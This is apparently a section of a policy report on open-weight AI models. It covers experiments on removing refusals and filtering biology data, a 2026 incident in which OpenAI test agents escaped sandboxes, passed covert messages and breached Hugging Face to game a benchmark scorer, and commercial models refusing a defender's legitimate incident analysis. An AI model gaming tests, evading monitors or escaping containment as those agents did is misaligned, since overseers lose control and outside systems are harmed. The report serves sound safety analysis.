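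## Experiments on whether safeguards survive release

Measurements of the capability lag show what open models can do, but a model that can do something dangerous may still refuse to. Safeguards that lasted after release would help both camps, because openness advocates could publish more capable models and safety advocates would have less to fear from them. Some safeguards train a model to refuse dangerous requests, while others keep it from learning dangerous information. In experiments so far, the first kind has not lasted, but the second kind has lasted much better, at least in biology.

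### Removing a model's refusals

A model that refuses to answer a question usually still contains the answer. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers removed the larger model's refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. OpenAI had trained the original with its latest safety methods, so a lack of effort on safety does not explain why the refusals could be removed.

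Z.ai spent part of its two-week delay strengthening GLM-5.3's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A month after the weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past those controls between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated attacks. After Anthropic's researchers altered the model to weaken its refusals, GLM-5.3 had a refusal rate of 6% and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash 14%, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Kumari reports that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

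The same simple techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. That comparison favours closed models, but it does not show that Anthropic can make refusals permanent, because published weights would not include its screening of users' requests.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Since OpenAI expected attackers to remove the refusals, it also tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become without them. Wallace's team imagined attackers who could not train such a model from scratch but had skilled engineers, expert data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. Acting as these attackers, the team trained one version of the model on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking exercises.

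The biology version improved substantially. On a test that asked for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version stayed well below the experts on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had made extra training data to fix that weakness. Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level, it scored one point higher on one of the four internal tests and lower on the other three.

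Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They may also have understated what a determined attacker could achieve, because their training sets were small and their tools simple. OpenAI had its own Safety Advisory Group review the results and consulted outside experts, but it was still judging its own release.

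The hacking results were different. The published model had never refused a request in the hacking tests, so the team had no refusals to remove. Training raised its score on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, with the model managing its time badly, mishandling its tools or giving up on promising ideas.

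This result was reassuring in 2025 because it meant that extra hacking practice would not turn gpt-oss into a dangerous hacker, but it is less reassuring about later models. If gpt-oss lacked general competence, any developer that made a better programming assistant would also make a better hacker. A year later, GLM-5.3 was building working attacks. A worst-case study therefore shows whether one model is safe to publish, and developers have to repeat it for the next one.

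### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a well-known method that trains a model against a simulated attacker to make it harder for real attackers to alter. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), two later studies found that the method struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. The paper also reports that attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small adjustment of the weights.

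O'Brien and colleagues tested another method, circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal calculations become scrambled when it processes harmful text. An earlier comparison had rated it the most resistant method. It worked well against people who attacked the model only through questions. But when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological weapons, the protection quickly disappeared. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accidental erosion.

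These failures probably have a common cause. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that training at the end changes a model's behaviour without deeply changing what it has learned, so a little more training brings the knowledge back.

Given this history, safety advocates can reasonably ask that a new safeguard survive some years of attacks on harmless models before anyone relies on it for a dangerous one. If a company had published a dangerous model in 2024 because it trusted tamper-resistant training, that model would still be in circulation.

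### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep models from learning about biological weapons during training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Some were trained on all the text, while for others a filter first removed documents related to biological weapons.

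The filter checked each document for a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few to be flagged. In the two-stage version, a small AI model read the flagged documents and decided which were about dangerous topics. This used less than 1% as much computing power as training the main model. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text.

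O'Brien and colleagues needed a better test of the filter than the usual one, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A model could score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing at random. They therefore removed questions that were easy to guess, and made another version in which models judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed.

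The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning much better than the alternatives. The team trained them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing topics, more than any comparable study had tried, and they still knew far less about those topics than the unfiltered model. The best earlier methods had failed after less than a tenth as much training.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 305 million tokens "is not a very large amount". It is about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two advanced chips. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good material. The attack data was part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. They do not know how much of it an attacker would need.

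As a precaution, the team did not release its dataset of filtered text. Both camps demand that developers explain how they filtered their data, but a precise list of the removed documents would show anyone who wanted to restore the knowledge what to train the model on. Developers could publish the filter's rules and show the list only to vetted auditors, though everyone else would then have to trust the auditors.

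Removing only part of the material seems to achieve little. Before training gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out some hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been halved, and the two did about equally well on biology tests. If a fact appears in many documents, a model can probably still learn it from half of them.

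O'Brien and colleagues also mixed deliberately false biology text into the final stage of training, hoping to make the filtered models harder to retrain, but this often raised the models' test scores. They suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, helped the models guess well on the tests.

### Information supplied at run time

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the relevant summary. Filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking often prevented models from answering even when the answer was in the text. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

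*Deep Ignorance* points out that a person who can find a document does not need a model to find it. This argument is convincing for a model that merely copies facts from a summary, but less so for one that could read 200 papers and explain why an experiment had failed, since few novices could do that with the same papers. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the web browser. Filtering may therefore protect less and less as models get better at reasoning about what they read. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were too small to test this, and nobody had trained them to follow instructions or act as agents.

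Filtering also works much better for facts than for behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic and harmful text from training data, and their models sometimes resisted certain attacks less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a model may need to have seen toxic text to recognise and avoid it, while precise scientific knowledge comes from relatively few documents that a filter can remove. If they are right, filtering would do little about loss of control, because a model doesn't need rare facts to deceive people, just as it doesn't need them to be rude.

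### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable parts

A filter takes knowledge away from everyone, including people who make vaccines. To serve them, a developer would have to train a second model without the filter, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. In his July reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei described research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" as a promising way to make open models safer. He was almost certainly referring to gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), the method introduced in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026).

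One method adds several small modules to each layer of a language model, one for each sensitive field. When the training text is about virology, the virology module always learns from it, the shared part of the model learns from it only about half the time, and the other modules stay switched off. When the text is about anything else, the shared part learns, sometimes with one randomly chosen module switched on, so that it works well with or without the modules. After training, a developer can delete the virology module, which removes most of what the model learned about virology. Four modules can be kept or deleted in 16 combinations, so one training run could in principle produce 16 different models.

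Roland and colleagues score a model by the share of an ordinary model's training computation needed to predict a text equally well, so 0.6 means the model does as well as an ordinary one did after 60% of its training. In an experiment with children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics it was supposed to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one topic it was supposed to lose, it scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered models. Scores stay well above zero even when removal works, because a model that has never read a story about deadlines still knows how English sentences work. The gap between kept and removed topics widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

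GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when the labels were incomplete. The team trained models on realistic data in which half the text had no subject label. A filter lets unlabelled virology through, and the filtered models scored 0.85 on the subjects they were meant to lose, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. The team thinks that once a module has specialised in virology, it also absorbs much of the unlabelled virology text. This could matter a great deal in practice, because no developer can label billions of documents perfectly.

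The evidence on tampering is much weaker. When Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models to recover a deleted subject, GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering did. But they used only about half a million tokens, while *Deep Ignorance* used about 600 times as many, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Their largest model has only about 1/150 as many parameters as GLM-5.3.

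Two related proposals would store the dangerous knowledge differently. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which only some of many specialised sub-networks process each piece of text. Many large open models, including gpt-oss, have this design. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a way to give different users different levels of access without distributing extra parameters. However, if the restricted abilities stay in the published weights, that protection lasts only until an outsider finds out how to unlock them, a problem that developers avoid if they delete a module before release.

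Openness advocates could object to deleted modules for the same reason some of them object to permanent access tiers. The developer would keep the complete model and decide who else may use it, and the public version would always be incomplete.

### Why biology and hacking may need different rules

Roland's team included cybersecurity among its removable fields, but its data for that field consisted of academic papers, and ordinary program code stayed in the shared part of the model. Deleting the module therefore removed knowledge of the research literature, which is different from the ability to find mistakes in a program. The team could also remove a module for the programming language Lisp without much damage to the rest of the model, but removing Lisp would not help against hackers, who need the same popular languages as everyone else.

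Finding a software flaw to fix it takes almost the same skill as finding one to exploit it, and most of that skill is ordinary programming. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate dangerous and useful abilities that overlap this much.

Developers still have some choice about how much hacking skill to add. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Another developer could leave that practice out, but it is unclear how much this would help. The gpt-oss results suggest that general competence matters more than specialised practice, and an attacker could provide the practice later.

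If this difference between the fields holds, a single danger threshold for all open models would make little sense. In biology, a developer might be able to publish a very capable general model, provided that its filtered version still lacked dangerous knowledge when experts attacked it with fine-tuning and a web browser. Safety advocates who accepted the biological evidence would then lose their main biological reason for opposing the release. In hacking, the developer could not offer a version that programs well but can't attack, so the release decision would depend on timing, such as how long defenders had already had a comparable model. Openness advocates who accepted the hacking evidence could no longer expect better training to solve this problem.

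Filtering seems to work best in biology, where it is needed most. Even if safeguards lasted only there, they would still protect against the danger that is hardest to defend against.

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing could allow different rules for different fields, but only if testers attack the safeguards as OpenAI did. Testing only the published version would not distinguish a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that has it but refuses to share it.

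### What remains unsolved

The most useful next experiment would repeat *Deep Ignorance* with a frontier model. *Deep Ignorance* compared nearly identical models trained with and without the filter to isolate the filter's effect. A frontier developer would have to pay for two complete training runs to do the same. Several companies could share the cost, or a government could pay and keep the unfiltered model private. Testers with the budget and skill of a professional team would then try to restore the missing knowledge.

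People also combine open models in ways that a test of a single model would miss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites 2024 research showing that when users merge the weights of several models into one, a single badly aligned model can make the merged model badly aligned too. If someone merged a filtered model with an unfiltered one that has the same structure, researchers would need to test how much of the missing knowledge came back.

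Filtering takes so little computing power that most developers could do it. But even a perfect filter protects only the models that use it, and an attacker needs only one capable model without one.

No test can show that a safeguard will last forever, since attackers may find better methods after the test ends, but a temporary safeguard may be enough. If filtering kept dangerous biological help out of open models for five years, it would lengthen the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. Developers would therefore learn more by asking how long a safeguard is likely to last, and how long society needs it to, than by asking whether anyone can ever break it.

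## Incidents with autonomous agents and open models

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into Hugging Face, and both camps have cited the attack ever since.

### How the attack happened

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had weakened their refusals and switched off the screening it applies to customers. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to supply agents with software packages.

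Many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of these agents started leaving messages for others in Artifactory folder names.

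OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examine the records on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI dates the main steps as follows:

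- *9 July.* An agent took control of an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left unsecured. The agents used it as a base outside OpenAI.
- *10 July.* An agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them.
- *11 July.* Agents uploaded malicious datasets that exploited two unknown flaws, first to read secrets on Hugging Face's servers and then to run commands there.
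- *12 July.* Agents gained control of several groups of servers and collected passwords and keys for databases, code and cloud services.

The attack ended on 13 July and did little lasting damage, despite the access the agents had gained. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, which seemed to concern ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. It found no sign of tampering with public models.

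Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the test's solutions, as Hugging Face had believed. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, but of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined.

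OpenAI noticed the attack very late. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what those sightings meant. An alarm went off on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. It admitted this publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

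OpenAI then locked away the research model, delayed its largest training runs and began requiring automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning in tests of its most capable models. Schneier, a security expert, asked why prosecutors were not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. He also thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

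### What the closed models refused to do

The claim that closed American models refused to help Hugging Face is well supported, though some retellings exaggerate it. It comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026. The company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, using requests that contained real attack commands. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

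Hugging Face did not name the providers at first. Its 27 July report identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). All of these accounts rely on Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. But the refusals are easy to believe, since providers built these safeguards to block this kind of material.

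Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so it didn't have to send logs containing stolen credentials outside the company. The model helped reconstruct the timeline and decode most of the agents' encrypted commands. The company says AI analysis reduced days of work to hours.

The headline of an opinion article, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), credits GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack, but the disclosure credits it only with the analysis. A monitoring system that uses language models first flagged the intrusion, and Hugging Face stopped it by closing the flaws, rebuilding servers and replacing credentials. Open models may have done somewhat more than analysis, since OpenAI (2026) wrote that Hugging Face had begun containment with them too. The executive who told Cybernews that Hugging Face could not get access to capable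 enough models was slightly wrong, because it had access but the models refused the work.

### What each camp concluded

Some openness advocates drew their conclusions before anyone knew whose agents were responsible for the attack. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* on 20 July that Hugging Face's Clem Delangue said open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He argued that defenders need the same abilities as attackers, who ignore guardrails, and that open source is the fastest way to provide them. He thought his team had caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved, but it turned out that no human had directed it.

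OpenAI's admission gave openness advocates a second argument, that keeping a model closed does not make it safe. Three days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others wrote in the industry's open letter that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as quoted in The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*.

David Sacks instead argued that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. This would loosen the restrictions on closed models but would not make any of them open. Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

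Safety advocates took the attack as evidence that autonomous agents are already hard to contain, and that the danger will grow if anyone can run them. OpenAI makes a similar argument, calling the attack a "warning shot". It expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon and warns that others may use them for deliberate attacks. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its own failure as a warning about everyone's models. Its admission that highly capable agents can work around its technical controls is more convincing because it reflects badly on the company.

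### Testing the case for openness

The attack is good evidence that closed development can be dangerous to outsiders. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the research model existed, or that copies of it were cheating and sharing exploits. But openness about released models, such as publishing the weights of every product, would not have changed the July test, because the model that did most of the damage was unreleased. Outside auditors or a duty to report the problems seen in May might have prevented the attack, and safety advocates have been asking for both.

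The case that defenders need model weights is stronger, but it depends on their alternatives. A company could approve trusted defenders in advance and relax its safeguards for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack. Organisations that had applied in time would avoid refusals, but they would still have to send sensitive logs to an outside company, which could withdraw their access. In July, a defender relying on OpenAI's models would have needed OpenAI's permission to use them to investigate OpenAI's own agents. This is a good argument for having at least one capable model that no supplier controls.

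Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack is not an argument for publishing every model, because GLM-5.2 was good enough for that analysis despite being several months behind the best closed models at hacking. But Z.ai had released it only about a month earlier. If Z.ai had held it back for six months, Hugging Face would have had to rely on an older open model, and it is unclear how well that would have worked.

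The same release also helped attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June, before the attack, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Hugging Face had a security team and computers that could run a large model. A small hospital has neither, so it might gain much less from the weights than an attacker would.

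### Testing the case for caution

OpenAI's agents got round serious attempts to contain them. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and removed their access, the agents regained internet access and a working message board the same day. But the conditions were unusually bad, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, given many of them tasks they could not complete, and switched off protections it normally uses. When it later tested models with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tests fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

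OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation, with hindsight. Still, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. The breach was therefore partly the result of ordinary failures to follow up, rather than of an AI system that could not be contained.

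These qualifications are less reassuring about open models than about closed ones. Most of the protections that OpenAI had switched off were outside the weights, and someone who downloads a model has to add such protections themselves, which they may not do. OpenAI could also restrict access to its research model afterwards, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public.

The agents succeeded partly because hundreds of them pooled discoveries over several days, using far more computing power than a hobbyist could afford. A person running a few copies of an equally capable open model would be less likely to cause a similar incident by accident. A well-funded criminal group or a government could cause one on purpose, even if the model did not misbehave.

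The part of the argument about open models is still a prediction, since no real case of an open model breaking into outside systems without instructions has been confirmed. In September, Reuters found at least 20 studies documenting deception, concealed failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. Unlike in the American cases, there was no evidence that any had independently escaped its operator's control, The Straits Times reports. These findings are a fair guide to the most capable open models, which in those months were Chinese.

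### Recorded misuse of open models and agent software

People have deliberately misused open models, but it is often hard to tell how much the openness contributed. In the most serious claim, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reports that Chinese state-linked hacking groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and for writing malware. According to OODA Loop, the groups mainly use open-weight models, although the researchers could not always identify which model a group had used.

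According to CybersecAsia, hackers still want Western models but must work considerably harder to get past their safeguards. Kimi K3 is more capable than DeepSeek's models but too expensive to use widely, so they usually choose DeepSeek. This supports the safety advocates' view that weak safeguards attract attackers, and suggests that the most capable open model is not necessarily the most misused.

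TeamT5's figure is weaker evidence that open weights caused the increase. The groups might have attacked more often anyway, and a group without access to DeepSeek might have tried harder to get past a Western model's safeguards. DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, so hackers can use them without downloading the weights. The finding that these groups use AI heavily is therefore better supported than any estimate of how much harm the published weights added.

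Closed models have also helped criminals. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes a hack in which the attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The attacker was not an expert, but the models supplied much of the technical skill and put up very little resistance once the requests were framed in the right way. It is much more certain which models were used here than in TeamT5's count. The article argues that Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own machines, could now do the same. If so, the open model's marginal risk for this kind of crime is small, though mainly because the closed models' safeguards worked so badly.

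Sellers on the dark web advertised a toolkit called Xantharox as a custom-made AI for hacking. Google's researchers found that it combined open-source agent software, including Crush and Hexstrike AI, with publicly available models such as Google's own Gemini, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. The software that connected the models to hacking tools was open, but at least some of the models were closed, so it would be wrong to count this as a case of open-weight misuse. Restricting weights would not remove the agent software, while better screening by Google might make the toolkit less useful.

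In July the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, by an agent it called Jadepuffer. It later found a version that targeted companies' trained AI models, which are expensive to replace. Forlini's account does not identify the model behind the attacks. Autonomous attacks are alarming whether the model is open or closed, but these attacks can't support either camp's position on publishing weights until someone establishes which model was used.

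### Why the record is incomplete

Developers of closed models can search their logs for misuse and link separate attacks to one account. Nobody has such logs for downloaded models, so investigators must rely on traces attackers leave behind, which may not identify the model. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish, and an unidentified model running on the attacker's own computers adds to that difficulty.

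When Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, it had thousands of recorded actions but could not tell whether the attacker was using a closed or an open model. The answer came from OpenAI's own records. If an anonymous group had run an open model on rented computers, Hugging Face might never have found out.

Closed developers' records have a different weakness, since the companies decide what to publish. Hugging Face went public before OpenAI knew of its own involvement, so the incident does not show whether OpenAI would have disclosed such an attack if the victim had missed it. OpenAI also set the dates for the independent investigation, which left out the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the findings. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Wijk and colleagues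 say they mentioned every redaction important to their conclusions, and they took no payment from OpenAI. But they had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They acknowledge that they could not rule out deception by the model.

These gaps distort incident counts. Known incidents will include many involving closed models, because their developers have the logs and sometimes publish what they find, and few involving open models, because hardly anyone can trace them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open models caused ten serious unauthorised attacks in a year and that investigators had a 5% chance of tracing each one to the model. There would be about a 60% chance that the public record contained none of them. If the chance of tracing each attack were 50%, that probability would fall to about 0.1%,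 so having no such attacks on record would be much more reassuring.

Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. The lack of a confirmed escape by an open model should make people somewhat less worried, especially about large attacks, which are harder to hide. It is very weak evidence about small ones.

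## Alignment research and joint testing with open models

The investigators of the July attack saw the agents' records only because OpenAI gave them access. Alignment researchers outside the big companies constantly face this problem, because the developer of a closed model decides what they can examine. Some of them defend open weights for this reason, although they fear the same disasters as other safety advocates. Most of these defenders have also said, or shown by their actions, which releases they would not defend.

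### Work that needs the weights

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, change with each piece of text. Interpretability researchers study activations to learn how a model reaches its answers. If a team notices that one pattern of activations is strong whenever a model lies, the pattern might cause the lying or merely accompany it. A team with the weights can test this by suppressing the pattern while the model runs and seeing whether the lying stops. A team using only a chat service could collect more examples of lying but couldn't run this test.

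Beren Millidge (2023), in *Open source AI has been vital for alignment*, considers what would have happened if everyone had stopped publishing large models in 2019, leaving Google's early language model BERT as the last open one. Some interpretability work would have continued on BERT and on image recognition models. But almost all the later work on language models used GPT-2 and Llama, and outsiders could not have done it without those models. That work includes the discovery that researchers can easily steer a model by changing its activations. Llama also let outsiders experiment with training on human feedback, which mostly large companies had done until then, and Millidge credits the outsiders with several improvements.

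Research on removing dangerous knowledge shows why testers need the weights too. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model to lose what it knows about a subject. Afterwards it fails questions on that subject, so a tester who could only chat with the model would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But Tse and colleagues cite research in which attackers restored the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on as few as ten unrelated examples, or by altering its activations.

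Researchers also build models with a deliberate flaw, so that they can study the flaw or check whether a detection method finds it. This work does not always require access to a model's weights. In its main experiment, one team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the closed model GPT-4o to write insecure code, and found that it became malicious in other ways. Other researchers then reproduced the effect in small open models and looked for its cause, which did require the weights. They found a pattern of activations whose removal made the models behave much better.

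### How much research uses open models

Nobody seems to have counted how much safety research depends on open models, though several studies come close. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, reviewed 516 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open model families in the title or abstract. In 242 of them, the researchers had used a model in a way that required its weights. They also looked at 137 papers that used closed models, and sorted all the uses into eight kinds:

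- Five were impossible without weights, such as compressing a model or combining two.
- Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly needed weights, because companies allow only limited versions of either.
- Prompting, which means sending a model inputs and studying its outputs, needed no weights. The closed-model papers did almost nothing else.

This is good evidence about what weights make possible, but weak evidence about how much research needs them, because the team chose papers that mentioned open models. Much safety work can also be done by prompting alone, including most tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

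*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about how models behave, drawn from papers accepted in 2024 and 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. For both open and closed models, most findings are based on comparing measurements. Findings based on changing something inside a model, or on observing it directly, come mostly from open models. Its makers used one language model to extract the findings and another to check them, but did not assess whether the original papers were right.

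*Position* (2025), which argues that frontier laboratories should publish small models, counts more than 60 peer-reviewed safety studies that used descendants of Meta's LLaMA. The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts 954 safety papers for 2026, of which 150 had a link to the dedicated safety organisations and funders that its writers track. For 2019 it counts nine, of which five had such a link. The post does not record which models the researchers used, so the two sources can't be combined to calculate the share of safety papers that used LLaMA descendants.

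The 954 papers do support another of Millidge's arguments, that most people who could help with alignment are outside the large laboratories. He guessed in 2023 that even the largest had no more than about 50 people each working on interpretability and alignment. He wrote that researchers at these laboratories follow each other's work closely, while students and hobbyists try more varied ideas. He conceded that a laboratory can exploit a successful idea much faster than students and hobbyists can.

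Much of this outside research now relies on Chinese models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles in all fields. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44% used an open-weight one. Chinese models accounted for the recent growth in open-weight use, while use of Llama and Mistral fell. After statistical adjustment, about 9% of papers with no visible link to China used Chinese open models and about 19% used other open models, so cutting off the Chinese ones would affect about a third of the open-model work in that group. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

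### Where these researchers would stop

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as an online chat group for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. Stella Biderman, who now leads it, told the US Senate in a written statement that the founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was holding back research on its abilities, limits and biases. Over two years they published three models, each of which was for a time the world's largest open-source language model.

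EleutherAI argued in *Why Release a Large Language Model?* that a tiny fraction of bad actors do almost all the damage and that well-funded ones could build such models anyway. The group also wanted interpretability research to happen soon. PulseAugur's summary of the post, published under the same title, describes the group's belief that the models of the day were not world-ending and that researchers should study them before far more powerful and perhaps uncontrollable ones arrived. This argument for studying current models does not cover a model that could itself cause a catastrophe.

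EleutherAI has not said where that limit lies. In 2024 the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public about open weights and received 332 comments. EleutherAI replied that restrictions were costly and brought comparatively little benefit, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Its practice gives a clearer indication. Biderman and nine others wrote *Deep Ignorance* and kept their collection of filtered biological text private. She evidently accepts that some material should stay unpublished, even in research meant to make open models safer.

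Millidge was more explicit. He would call open models harmful on balance in either of two situations:

- Open models lead the field, so that they break new ground instead of following where closed laboratories have already been.
- Developers publish code for capable agents that can escape their users and survive on the internet by themselves.

Neither situation has clearly happened. Open models still trail closed ones, and Epoch's average lag for 2026 was no shorter than its average for the years around his essay. The agents that escaped in July were closed. But only the capability lag separates them from his second situation, and there is no reason to expect a similar open agent to stay out of reach for long.

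His case also depends on his judgement that scams, propaganda and help with crime could not end humanity, and that existing laws would deal with them tolerably well. The danger he feared was a population of agents working against people. Someone who thinks, like Amodei, that a model could help one person start a pandemic would want to add a third item to Millidge's list. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows for such an addition. It calls open source very valuable for alignment, but predicts that attack will outpace defence in the long run because people can strengthen their infrastructure much more than their bodies.

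Judd Rosenblatt runs AE Studio, which developed removable modules with Anthropic. In a company press release (2026), he supports publishing very capable models after removing their dangerous knowledge, and he wants the strongest of them to be American. He also says that simulated attackers failed to train the knowledge back in. That is true of the small attacks his colleagues tried, but a developer that assumed it was also true of larger ones might publish a model too soon.

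### Connor Leahy's change of position

In 2019, Leahy spent about two weeks rebuilding the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI was then withholding. He planned to publish his version, but people from MIRI persuaded him that this would set a bad precedent. The next year he co-founded EleutherAI to do much the same with GPT-3. He told VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* that convincing machine-written text would get cheaper whether or not EleutherAI released anything, and that the group could do the most good by giving academics access and doing its own safety research.

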